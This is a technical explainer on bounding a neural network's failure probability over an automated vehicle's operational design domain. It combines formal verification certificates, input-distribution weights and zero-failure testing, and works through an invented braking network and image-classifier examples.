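# Bounding failure probability over an operational design domain from certified regions and an input distribution

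## The claim to be supported and the terms it uses

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and traffic, in which the makers of an automated system intend it to operate. Many such systems contain neural networks, which engineers evaluate in two main ways. Testing means running the network on sample inputs and counting the errors. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the network behaves acceptably on every input in some region, including untested ones. Each proof covers only a small region, but whoever approves or buys the system wants to know about the whole ODD. To bound the failure probability over the ODD, engineers combine the proofs with an estimate of how often the system will meet inputs that the proofs do not cover.

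In an invented example, a car's automatic braking system includes a network that receives the gap to the vehicle ahead in metres and the closing speed in metres per second, then decides whether to brake. An engineer has run a verifier (a program that proves properties of networks) on thousands of small rectangles, each covering a range of gaps and closing speeds, and it has proved the network correct on 12,000 of them. She now has to tell an approval authority how often the network will decide wrongly across all the driving the car is meant for, but she doesn't yet know how much of that driving falls within the 12,000 rectangles. The same difficulty arises with real cars, which are more complex than this example.

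Authorities judge risk over the whole domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations within the ODD. UN News (2026) reported in June on a UN regulation that requires automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver and manufacturers to supply evidence from simulation, track tests and road trials. That regulation is not yet law, but according to the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to the parties on 30 July, it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

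### The domain and the inputs

The usual definition of an ODD comes from SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats it along with the typical restrictions: environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Two examples in Standardland's *ODD* show how much these restrictions can vary. One is a feature for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. The other is a driverless vehicle that keeps to a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

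Mathematically, an ODD is a set. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) treats each operating condition as a point in a space with one axis per parameter (speed, altitude, rainfall and so on), and the ODD as a region of that space. The method builds this region from recorded data. When several records fall into the same small cell, it keeps one and stores the number of visits as supporting evidence, but that number does not affect the region's shape. A condition that the system met once therefore contributes as much to the ODD as one it met ten thousand times. This is sensible for deciding whether the system is inside its domain at a given moment, but the ODD does not weight conditions by how often they occur, so those weights have to be supplied separately.

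An *input* is whatever the network receives at one time. It may be a camera frame (a list of several million pixel values), a feature vector (a shorter list of numbers extracted by earlier processing), or a state such as the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. The braking network's input is a state with two entries. The ODD limits which inputs can occur. For example, a car that stays off motorways will rarely close on anything at 40 metres per second. But most ODDs describe roads and weather, and nobody writes them as lists of network inputs.

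The *input distribution*, P, is the probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets in operation. It assigns every region of the input space the probability that the next input falls there. The *failure probability per input*, p, is the probability that the next input drawn from P gives an unacceptable output. Let F(x) equal 1 if the network's output at x is unacceptable and 0 if it is acceptable. Then

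p = ∫ F(x) P(x) dx,

where P(x) is the density of P at x and the integral runs over all inputs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, start from this formula, with misclassification as the failure. The integral adds up the probability of all the places where the network fails. If the braking network errs throughout one patch of its input space and nowhere else, and one input in 10,000 falls in that patch, then p = 10⁻⁴, whether the patch is wide or narrow.

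P cannot be observed directly because it describes driving that has not happened yet. An engineer instead uses an estimate, Q, from driving logs, simulation or expert judgment, and any figure she calculates with Q applies to P only to the extent that the two agree. Ordinary test accuracy has the same weakness. As Zhao and colleagues observe, it estimates p only if the test set represents operation, and developers often deliberately balance their data across categories.

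### What a verifier proves

In *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a verifier takes a classifier, an input and a distance. It either proves that the classifier gives the same answer at every point within that distance of the input, or returns "unknown". More generally, a verifier can take a network, a region and a property of the output, and try to prove that the property holds throughout the region. A *certified region* is one for which such a proof exists.

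The braking network first needs a standard of acceptable behaviour. For two vehicles in line at constant speeds, the European Commission defines time to collision as the gap divided by the relative speed. Suppose the car must brake when the time to collision is below 2.2 seconds, must not brake when it is above 4 seconds, and may do either in between. In the box of inputs with gaps g from 20 to 21 metres and closing speeds v from 10 to 10.5 metres per second, the time to collision ranges from about 1.9 seconds (at g = 20, v = 10.5) to 2.1 seconds (at g = 21, v = 10). The car must therefore brake everywhere in the box, because the time to collision is always below 2.2 seconds.

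Does the network brake everywhere in it? Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic that fits on a page, that the network has only two internal units:

a = max(0, 3v − g)

b = max(0, g − 2v)

The network brakes when the score s = a − 2b is positive. The verifier computes the range of each quantity over the whole box instead of trying individual points. The term 3v − g is smallest at v = 10, g = 21, where it equals 9, so a is at least 9. The term g − 2v is largest at the same corner, where it equals 1, so b is at most 1. The score is therefore at least 9 − 2 = 7 throughout the box, so the network brakes at every point in it.

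Two inequalities cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the box. The proof does not use P, so it would still hold if traffic changed and this combination of gap and speed became far more common or never occurred again. It does not apply at a gap of 21.1 metres, which lies outside the box.

A deployed network has far more units, and the ranges become harder to work out. Brau and colleagues distinguish complete verifiers, which produce a counterexample whenever the property fails, from incomplete ones, which may not. Complete verification of the common networks built from units like a and b is NP-complete, which in practice means that the worst-case cost climbs steeply with network size. Recent verifiers therefore often work with an outer approximation, a set that is sure to contain every output the network can produce on the region and perhaps others besides. If the whole approximation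 is acceptable, so is the network. If part of it is not, the network may still be fine, and the verifier returns "unknown". An unproved region is thus a region without evidence, which is different from a region where the network is known to fail. (A proof that the output stays constant also leaves open whether the constant output is correct; the braking box avoids the problem because the right answer there follows from arithmetic.)

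### Why the certificates need weights

Suppose the braking network's input space covers gaps from 0 to 200 metres and closing speeds from 0 to 40 metres per second. Boxes the size of the one above, one metre by half a metre per second, divide it into 200 × 80 = 16,000 pieces. The engineer has proofs for 12,000 of them, or 75% of the area. Calling the network "75% verified" would mean almost nothing, because the figure doesn't account for how often inputs from each box occur.

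Suppose first that the 4,000 boxes without a proof are exactly those with closing speeds above 30 metres per second. A car reaches such a closing speed when it approaches a nearly stationary vehicle at over 108 km/h. Perhaps one input in 100,000 has a closing speed that high, in which case the proofs cover 99.999% of the inputs the car will encounter.

Now suppose that the missing boxes lie elsewhere and include those for queueing traffic, with gaps of 5 to 25 metres and closing speeds below 3 metres per second. There are only 120 such boxes, 0.75% of the area, but a city car might well spend 60% of its time in them. The engineer still has 12,000 proofs covering 75% of the area, yet most of the car's driving now falls outside them. More proofs would not necessarily help. If she proved another 3,880 boxes, all except those for queueing traffic, the proofs would cover 99.25% of the area but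 only 40% of the inputs.

Software engineers faced a version of this problem well before anyone verified neural networks. Customers use some functions of a large program constantly and others hardly ever, so a tester who treats them all alike will spend most of the budget on code that seldom runs. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) set out a systematic way to determine the *operational profile*, his term for a quantitative description of how people will use a system, and proposed allocating development effort to functions according to use. Musa's (1999) slides for a telephone product include an example table of operations with their probabilities. A voice call with no pager that somebody answers has probability 0.18, the same call unanswered 0.17, and a fax call 0.15. These three make up half of all use, so under Musa's approach they should get roughly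 half of the testing.

The input distribution P is an operational profile for a neural network. It differs from a telephone product's profile mainly in using a density instead of a table, because gaps, speeds and, in effect, images vary continuously, whereas a telephone product has a countable list of operations. Weighting inputs by their probability can matter even in a very small problem. Zhao and colleagues divided a square of two-dimensional inputs into 250 × 250 cells and estimated a classifier's error rate in each one. The average error rate was 0.0030 with all cells weighted equally and 0.0049 with each cell weighted by its estimated probability of use. The weighted average was over 60% higher because the inputs and the classifier's mistakes both clustered near the middle of the square, around the boundary between the two classes. On a second synthetic dataset, where the inputs were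 spread almost evenly, the unweighted and weighted averages were nearly the same, at 0.0080 and 0.0083. The input distribution is therefore needed to tell whether the unweighted average is a good approximation.

### What failure-free testing can show

The engineer has an alternative that needs no proofs at all. She can draw inputs from operation, run the network on them, and count failures. If the trials are independent and each fails with probability p, then the probability of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

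n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3 and ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p when p is small. Had the true failure probability been higher than p, a clean run of n trials would have happened less than one time in twenty. Read in the other direction, this is the *zero-failure bound*: after n independent trials without a failure, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The exact numbers of trials, rounded up, are as follows.

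| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free inputs at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 29,957,322 | 46,051,700 |

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) takes the figure of 4,603 from discussions about the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The target was a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand, where a demand is a set of circumstances that calls for a shutdown. The utility had a simulator that could generate representative demands, and the plan was to run 5,000 of them without a failure. A single failure would have raised the total needed for the same confidence to 6,636. Even then, the regulator would have had to license software with a known fault, which regulators are reasonably unwilling to do.

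Littlewood and Wright also distinguish two readings of "confidence". In the classical reading, 95% confidence means that 95% of the bounds the procedure might produce lie above the true p, not that this particular p has a 95% probability of being below the bound. A probability statement about p requires a prior distribution over p, and with a uniform prior the required number of trials changes by only one. On either reading, the calculation gives no information about how large p is if it exceeds the bound. The tester also cannot keep repeating the 4,603-demand test until the system passes. Littlewood and Wright point out that a system tested repeatedly will eventually pass, whatever its true failure probability, even if nobody repairs it.

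Independence is the assumption most likely to cause problems in a car. It was plausible for the reactor, where demands are far apart in time. A camera at 30 frames per second produces 299,572 frames in under three hours, but few people would accept them as independent trials, since each frame is almost a copy of the one before. The trials also have to be drawn from P, so testing needs the right input distribution as much as the certificates do.

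Even with both conditions met, the number of test inputs needed rises in proportion to 1/p. At 10⁻⁷ it is about 30 million independent inputs, each with a correct answer to compare against. The international functional-safety standard IEC 61508 has an annex on probabilistic arguments for software, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the annex is informative only, and the standard itself describes very high reliability as difficult to demonstrate this way. This calculation doesn't use the braking engineer's 12,000 proofs, so she would need the same 30 million inputs without them. For the proofs to support her claim, she has to find out how much of P they cover and treat every input they don't cover as a possible failure.

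## The bound and its premises

### Splitting the failure event

Let U be the union of all the certified regions. For the braking network, it is the area that the 12,000 boxes cover together. The next input falls either inside U or outside it, never both, so the failure probability per input is the sum of two parts:

p = P(failure and input in U) + P(failure and input outside U).

Each part is the probability that an input lands there multiplied by the probability that the network fails when it does. Write m for the *outside mass*, the probability that an input falls outside U. Write e for the *inside error*, the probability of failure given that the input lies in U, and f for the corresponding probability outside. Then

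p = (1 − m)e + mf.

This equation is exact, but the engineer doesn't know f. The verifier either returned "unknown" on the regions outside U or never ran there, so the proofs give her no information about how the network behaves on them. The only value that is certain not to be too low is the largest possible one, f = 1. Substituting it gives

p ≤ m + (1 − m)e.

The bound counts every outside input as a failure and adds the failures that occur inside. Assuming that no outside input fails (f = 0) gives a lower limit, p ≥ (1 − m)e. The two limits differ by m, so the outside mass is also the uncertainty in p that the proofs leave.

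Suppose the 12,000 boxes turn out to cover 99.9% of the inputs the car will meet, so m = 10⁻³, and suppose e = 10⁻⁶. (The inside error can be above zero even though every box has a proof, because the property a verifier proves and the behaviour a driver needs may differ.) Then

p ≤ 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻³.

Out of a million inputs, about 1,000 fall outside U, and all of them count as failures. About one of the 999,000 or so inside U fails, so nearly all of the bound comes from inputs outside U. Eliminating the errors inside U would lower the bound by 0.1%, whereas halving m would roughly halve it. To claim a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ with the same e, the engineer would need to reduce m to about 9 × 10⁻⁶, 110 times smaller than it is now.

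The true failure probability may be much lower than the bound. If the network failed on only one in a hundred inputs outside U, p would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, some ninety times below the bound. Claiming that lower figure would require testing the network on inputs outside U. Alternatively, the car could switch to a simpler safe behaviour whenever it receives such an input.

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) prove a special case of the bound in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, using outputs instead of inputs. If every output in a set is safe, and the network's output falls in that set with probability at least 1 − ε, then the output is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. This is the bound above with m = ε and e = 0. It requires outputs that are safe whatever the input was. The braking network has none, since "brake" is right in one box and wrong in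 another, so the engineer has to draw her regions in the input space.

### Adding up the regions

Inside U the network may be more reliable in some regions than in others. Call the regions U₁ to Uₖ, let wᵢ be the probability that an input falls in Uᵢ, and let eᵢ be the probability of failure given that it does. If no two regions overlap, then

p ≤ m + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ, where m = 1 − (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

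For the braking network, the engineer might sort the 12,000 boxes into three groups:

| Part of the input space | Probability of an input there | Failure probability there | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queueing traffic | 0.600 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Ordinary following | 0.390 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fast closing | 0.009 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Outside U | 0.001 | 1 (assumed) | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

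The total is again about 1.001 × 10⁻³. The inside error e, the weighted average of the first three failure probabilities, is again 10⁻⁶. Fast closing makes up less than 1% of the inputs but nearly a third of the inside failures.

This weighted sum comes from software testing. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, divide a program's inputs into classes, multiply the probability of each class by the failure rate within it, and add the products to get the program's failure rate. Zhao and colleagues, inspired partly by partition-based testing, apply the same sum to the cells of a classifier's input space. The bound treats everything outside U as one more class, with its failure rate set to 1.

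The sum is correct only if the classes form a partition, meaning that they do not overlap and that together they contain every input. Boxes on a grid come close to this automatically. They share edges, but when inputs vary continuously, the probability of landing exactly on an edge is zero. (A radar that rounds gaps to the nearest metre would put a great many inputs exactly on the edges, and the engineer would then have to assign each edge to one box.)

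Overlaps are more serious when someone runs the verifier on a neighbourhood around each recorded input, because similar recordings produce neighbourhoods that intersect. Suppose one region has probability 0.60, another has 0.39, and 0.05 of the probability lies in both. Adding the two gives a coverage of 0.99 and an outside mass of 0.01. The regions actually cover 0.60 + 0.39 − 0.05 = 0.94, so the true outside mass is 0.06, six times as large. Double counting can also make the error terms w₁e₁ and w₂e₂ too high, but that doesn't invalidate the bound, whereas overstating the coverage can.

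Hamlet and Taylor describe two ways to turn overlapping classes into a partition. A tester can cut out each intersection as its own class, or merge all the classes that overlap. Merging can leave only one class. For example, suppose each class consists of the inputs that execute a particular statement of a program. Every run executes the first statement, so its class contains every input and overlaps with all the others. Cutting out every intersection can produce up to 2ᵏ − 1 pieces from k overlapping regions. For the bound, it is enough to list the regions and assign each input to the first one that contains it, which never produces more pieces than there were regions.

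A property proved for every point of a region also holds at every point of any piece left after this trimming, but a failure rate measured over the whole region may be wrong for a piece. Hamlet and Taylor give the example of a program that fails on all inputs that execute both of two statements and succeeds on all inputs that execute only one of them. The failure rate over all inputs that execute the first statement is then an average of 0 and 1, which is wrong both for the inputs that also execute the second statement and for those that don't. An engineer who has trimmed a region should keep the original product of probability and failure rate as that region's contribution, because a piece cannot contain more failures than the whole region.

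### Estimates in place of exact values

The engineer will never know m and e exactly. At best she has upper limits on them, M and E. It may not be obvious that she can substitute these into the formula, because raising m makes the factor (1 − m) smaller. Rewriting the bound settles the matter:

m + (1 − m)e = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − e).

Increasing m or e can only shrink the product on the right, so the bound can only rise. Therefore p ≤ M + (1 − M)E. With M = 2 × 10⁻³ and E = 3 × 10⁻⁶, for example, p is at most about 2.003 × 10⁻³. The simpler bound M + E is larger by ME, which is 6 × 10⁻⁹ here.

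If M and E are estimated from samples, either may be too low. Suppose the procedure that produces M gives too low a limit with probability at most a₁, and the procedure that produces E does so with probability at most a₂. The combined bound can be wrong only if at least one limit is too low, which has probability at most a₁ + a₂, so the bound holds with confidence of at least 1 − (a₁ + a₂). With more than two estimated terms, the confidence is at least 1 minus the sum of all the aᵢ. The estimates need not be independent, so both may come from the same week of recorded driving, provided each is a valid limit by itself.

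Two limits, each at 95% confidence, give a total at 90% confidence. To reach 95% overall, the engineer could set each limit at 97.5%. The zero-failure bound would then need about 3.7/p trials per limit instead of 3/p, an increase of 23%.

The same rule requires far more data when there are thousands of terms. If the engineer estimated the error separately in each of the 12,000 boxes at 95% confidence, the aᵢ would add up to 600 and the rule would guarantee nothing. To get 95% confidence overall, she would need about 99.9996% in every box, which takes roughly 12.4/E failure-free inputs per box. For E = 10⁻⁶, that is 12.4 million inputs per box and about 149 billion in total, all with known correct answers. A single estimate over the whole of U at 95% confidence would take about 3 million.

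Hamlet and Taylor call this effect "divide and founder". In their version, a tester divides a program's inputs into L classes and wants the probability of a hidden failure anywhere in the program to be at most h. Each class must then meet the stricter limit 1 − (1 − h)^(1/L). With L = 20 and h = 0.001, the limit per class is about 0.00005. They consider the underlying model more questionable than the usual failure-rate model, but the arithmetic applies whenever many separate estimates must hold at once.

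Proofs add nothing to the sum of the aᵢ, because a correct proof does not depend on random sampling. The engineer can therefore use 12,000 certificates without losing any confidence, as long as she estimates the error across them together. Anderson and Sojoudi's method, by contrast, draws random inputs and chooses an output set that contains all the resulting outputs. The set therefore covers 1 − ε of future outputs only with high probability, which increases with the number of samples.

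### Perfect partitions and finite paths

Software testers long wanted certified regions but generally could not have them. Hamlet and Taylor call a class of inputs *homogeneous* if the program either succeeds on all of them or fails on all of them. One test per class would then be enough. Their example is a program that reads three lengths and names the type of triangle they form. Grouping its inputs by both the answer the specification requires and the answer the program prints produces homogeneous classes, because within each class the two answers either match for every input or differ for every input.

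The program is correct exactly when every class in which the two answers differ is empty. Testing cannot establish that these classes are empty. A tester who tries an equilateral triangle and gets "equilateral" learns that one of the matching classes has a member, but not whether some other triangle gets the wrong name. Showing that the mismatched classes are empty amounts to proving the program correct, which is why Hamlet and Taylor conclude that perfect classes cannot in general be achieved.

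Imperfect classes helped surprisingly little. In one case from a study by Duran and Ntafos that Hamlet and Taylor re-examined, running one test in each of 25 classes was about as likely to find a failure as running 32 random tests without classes. One successful test in each of 100 classes shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 25. A neural-network verifier produces homogeneous classes for part of the input space. The bound uses the verifier's proofs where they exist and assumes failure everywhere else, so it does not need the complete proof of correctness that a perfect partition would require.

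The use of an explicit input distribution goes back to the same period. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) introduced formulas that combine random test results, information about the input distribution, and prior assumptions about how likely the software is to fail. The inputs do not have to be equally likely, and an engineer can adjust the estimate when assumptions about the distribution change. Miller and colleagues thought this particularly suitable for reusable software, which may face different inputs in every product that contains it.

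Researchers who analyse probabilistic programs, which work with random or uncertain quantities, arrived at a very similar calculation. Such a program may have infinitely many paths, each a particular sequence of branches and loop repetitions. In *Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs*, Sankaranarayanan, Chakarov and Gulwani (2013) choose a finite set of paths and compute lower and upper limits on the probability of the event of interest along each one. They add up these limits, along with a "coverage" bound for the paths they left out. The resulting interval is guaranteed to contain the event's probability for the whole program.

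An invented program shows the resemblance. It reads a noisy sensor repeatedly until it gets a usable value, and each reading has a 90% chance of being usable. The program could continue forever, but runs with one, two or three readings have probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009, which add up to 0.999. Suppose analysis shows that these three paths produce a wrong result with a total probability between 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶. The unexamined runs have probability 0.001, and they might all be right or all be wrong. The whole program therefore gives a wrong result with probability between 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.003 × 10⁻³. The three paths correspond to the certified regions, and the 0.001 corresponds to the outside mass.

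The braking network is simpler than this program in one respect, since it always gives the same output for the same input and all the randomness comes from the traffic. *Probabilistic Output Analyses for Deterministic Programs* takes the input probabilities of such programs as known and bounds the output probabilities using ordinary program analyses, such as interval analysis, the kind of range calculation used to certify the braking box.

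*An Abstract Monte-Carlo Method for the Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* combines program analysis with random sampling, so its upper bounds hold only with a stated confidence. In one example, the method establishes with 99% confidence that a particular outcome has a probability below 0.848, even for the worst possible value of an unknown starting input between 0 and 1. An engineer who combines proofs with a sampled estimate of m also gets an upper bound that holds only with a stated confidence. However, the probabilities in program analysis are usually given, while the engineer is not given the distribution of gaps and closing speeds.

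### What has to be true

The inequality p ≤ m + (1 − m)e follows from the rules of probability and holds for any set U, even one with no certificates. Only the numbers that go into it can be wrong. The engineer's figure depends on four premises:

- The network in operation is the one she verified.
- The certificates are sound.
- The weights come from P.
- The certified property amounts to acceptable behaviour.

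Retraining a network, or storing its weights at lower precision to fit a cheaper chip, changes the function it computes. The two-unit braking network computes b = max(0, g − 2v) and brakes when a − 2b is positive. If an update changes the 2 in g − 2v to 1.6, then at a gap of 21 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a is still 9 but b rises from 1 to 5. The score falls to 9 − 10 = −1, so the car no longer brakes there, although it would hit the vehicle ahead in 2.1 seconds. The old proof applies only to the old network, so after any such change the engineer has to rerun the verifier on all 12,000 boxes and, since some may now fail, recalculate m.

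A verifier is *sound* if it reports a proof only when the property holds throughout the region. A programming error can make a verifier unsound, and so can rounding, if the verifier assumes exact arithmetic while the car computes with a limited number of digits. Rounding could hardly matter in the original braking box, where the score was at least 7, but it might in a box where the lowest score is a billionth above zero. Suppose a bug had produced worthless proofs for boxes that contain 1% of the inputs. Those boxes would belong outside U, so m would rise from 0.001 to 0.011, and the bound would be eleven times as high. If the engineer had estimated e by comparing the network's outputs with the correct ones on a large sample from U, any resulting failures could show up in that sample, but if she had set e to zero because of the proofs, she would have no warning.

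The weights affect both m and e. If she calculated m from motorway recordings but the car is driven in a city, the outside mass might be 10⁻² instead of 10⁻³, and the true bound would be ten times the one she reported, even though every proof would still be valid. The inside error can change even when the coverage does not. Suppose fast closing rises from 0.9% of the inputs to 9%, and queueing traffic falls by the same amount. With the failure probabilities in the table, the inside contribution increases from 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. She can recalculate the sum with new weights, as Miller and colleagues did for conventional software, but only if the failure probability within each group has not changed.

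Finally, a proof's usefulness depends on the property it establishes. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every image, which is perfectly robust but useless.

The braking property avoids that problem but could fail in another way. It lets the network wait until the time to collision has fallen to 2.2 seconds. Suppose the car needs to brake at 3 seconds on a wet road. A network that always waits until 2.2 seconds satisfies the property in every box but brakes too late there. If 10% of inputs occur on wet roads and 5% of those have a time to collision between 2.2 and 3 seconds, the network is wrong on 0.5% of all inputs, five times the bound of 10⁻³. More or smaller boxes would not help, because the network receives only the gap and the closing speed, which can be the same on wet and dry roads.

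## Errors that remain inside certified regions

The braking property was too lenient for a wet road. Camera networks pose a more basic problem. An engineer can use the gap and closing speed to calculate when a car must brake, but nobody has a formula that determines from pixel values whether a traffic light is red. Proofs about image classifiers therefore usually establish only that the output stays the same across a region. The error inside certified regions depends on how often that constant output is wrong.

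### Stable outputs and correct outputs

Some certificates prove that the network gives a required output, such as braking whenever the time to collision is below 2.2 seconds. Others prove only that the network gives the same label to every input near a given one.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a classifier *robust* at an input if it gives the same label to everything within a set distance, and *astute* if that label is also the true one. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong at some input, a certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong nearby. Certifying correctness would require the true label, or *ground truth*, while the model is running, and in their view no current approach comes close to that.

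Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, ran a certifier on the full test sets of six classifiers. He reported the share of inputs that were certified and the share that were both certified and correctly classified. Subtracting the second share from the first gives the share that were certified but misclassified.

| Test set | Wrong labels among all inputs | Inputs with a certificate | Wrong labels among inputs with a certificate |
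|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.6% | 95.7% | 0.4% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 10.9% | 83.7% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 42.3% | 46.1% | 22.1% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 28.1% | 82.9% | 24.4% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (62 handwritten characters) | 16.9% | 86.2% | 12.5% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (47 handwritten characters) | 16.4% | 77.8% | 8.4% |

If the test sets were representative of operation, the last column would be a rough estimate of the inside error. The classifiers label certified inputs correctly more often than inputs in general, but on HIGGS the difference is small, and nearly a quarter of the certificates are for wrong answers. A more accurate classifier would do better on every row, but its certificates still could not be used to tell which of its answers were wrong.

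### Regions with one true label

Suppose the engineer's car also has a camera network that classifies traffic lights as red or green, and she has divided part of its input space into non-overlapping regions, each with a constant output. If every image in a region shows a red light, the region has one true label, so the network is right on the whole region if it outputs "red" and wrong on all of it if it outputs "green". The failure probability there is exactly 0 or 1, so the region is one of Hamlet and Taylor's homogeneous classes.

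A region that crosses a true class boundary contains both red and green lights. A constant output cannot match both, so the network must be wrong on part of the region, and the proof of stability guarantees the error. The total contribution from inside U is therefore

(1 − m)e = (probability of the wholly wrong regions) + (probability of the wrong parts of regions that cross a boundary).

Suppose the certified regions contain 90% of the camera's inputs. Regions where every input gets the wrong label contain 0.03% of all inputs. Regions that cross a boundary contain another 0.01%, and a quarter of those inputs get the wrong label. The error rate inside the certified regions is then e = (0.0003 + 0.000025) / 0.9 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. If the engineer doesn't know what fraction of the inputs in boundary regions are mislabeled, she can count them all as errors, which gives e ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻⁴.

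Removing the wholly wrong regions from U would not improve the bound, because their 0.03% would move from the inside term to the outside mass, where it also counts as failure. Improving the bound would require retraining the network or making the car behave differently on those inputs.

If all the images in a region have the same true label, an evaluator could determine whether the network is right on the whole region from a single correctly labelled image. She would then need far fewer labels, but she first needs a reason to believe that her regions do not cross boundaries between true classes.

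### How far apart differently labelled inputs lie

Yang and colleagues offer a possible reason. They call a data distribution *r-separated* if any two inputs with different true labels are at least 2r apart. Two points in a ball of radius ε are at most 2ε apart, so if ε is smaller than r, no ball of radius ε can contain two inputs with different labels.

An estimate of r is half the distance between the closest pair of differently labelled examples in a dataset. Yang and colleagues measured this distance for four image datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

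| Dataset | Closest differently labelled pair | Resulting estimate of r | Typical radius in robustness experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

All four estimates exceed the typical radius, but Yang and colleagues computed the SVHN estimate after removing three of the 73,257 training examples. Two were copies of the same image with different labels, and the third was very noisy. With both copies left in, the distance between the closest pair, and therefore the estimate of r, would have been zero. Restricted ImageNet had three such pairs of duplicates. Removing a duplicate is reasonable if it was mislabelled, but if the image really is ambiguous, removing it hides a place where the true classes meet.

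New data can lower the estimate of r but never raise it, because each new example only adds pairs to the search for the smallest distance. An estimate from correctly labelled data is therefore never below the true r, and any error makes the regions look safer than they are. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses regions of radius 0.100 for CIFAR-10, where the estimate is 0.106. One new image at a distance of 0.15 from a differently labelled one would reduce the estimate to half that distance, 0.075, and the argument would no longer cover any of those regions. Dong and colleagues expect such cases as labelled data accumulate, and they assign a failure probability of 1 to any region found to contain two labels.

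Yang and colleagues state that they measured datasets, not the underlying distributions. They note that some dogs may look very much like cats, but that standard datasets mostly lack such images. In their measurements, no MNIST test image was closer than 0.812 to a differently labelled training image. If the 10,000 test images are independent draws from the operational input distribution, the zero-failure bound limits the probability that a new image will be within 0.737 of a differently labelled training image to about 3 × 10⁻⁴, at 95% confidence. This bound can support a modest claim, but it is 300 times too high to support an inside error of 10⁻⁶. It also doesn't cover distances to images outside the training set.

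People can construct pairs of images with different labels that are much closer than the closest such pair in the dataset, which was 0.737 apart. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits to change what human readers saw, and counted a success when more than 70% of readers agreed on a new digit. With no pixel changed by more than 0.3, an algorithm succeeded on 21% of images and manual editing on 26%. Each successful image is at most 0.3 from an original with a different label, so r is at most 0.15 across all images that people can read as digits, less than half the estimate from the dataset.

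Tramèr and colleagues also tested a classifier that was proven to keep the original label on 87% of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The classifier agreed with human readers on 60% of the images that an algorithm had altered within that limit, and on only 12% of those that people had altered. The proofs were valid, but the certified regions included images whose true label differed from the original.

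The bound weights each image by its probability in operation, so images like those of Tramèr and colleagues would add almost nothing to the inside error e if handwriting almost never produces them. Tramèr and colleagues accept that such images might never arise naturally. But if the engineer claims a bound of 10⁻⁶, the contribution from these images has to be below 10⁻⁶, and none of these datasets is large enough to show that.

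### How many labelled inputs the claim needs

The direct way to establish e is to draw inputs from operation, keep those that fall in U, and compare the network's outputs with the true labels. Showing that e is below 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence takes about three million independent inputs without an error, by the zero-failure bound. One error would raise the total to about 4.7 million. At ten seconds per label, labeling three million inputs would take over 8,000 hours. The stability proofs do not reduce the number of inputs needed here, because testing the network without any certificates would take the same number to show a failure probability below 10⁻⁶.

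The proofs would let the engineer use fewer labels if each certified region had only one true label. With 12,000 such camera regions, she could check the network's answers in all of them with 12,000 labels. But to claim e = 10⁻⁶, she would also have to show that at most a millionth of the inputs in U lie in regions that cross a boundary between true classes, in the parts where the network is wrong. Showing this by sampling would again take three million labelled inputs. To prove it, she would need an exact description of where the true classes meet, which would already have let her prove the network's answers correct.

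The labels would also have to be extremely reliable. The three examples that Yang and colleagues removed from SVHN make up about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of its training set, which is forty times the error rate she wants to establish. At that rate, three million examples would include around 120 flawed ones. Some would make correct outputs look like errors, and others might hide real errors.

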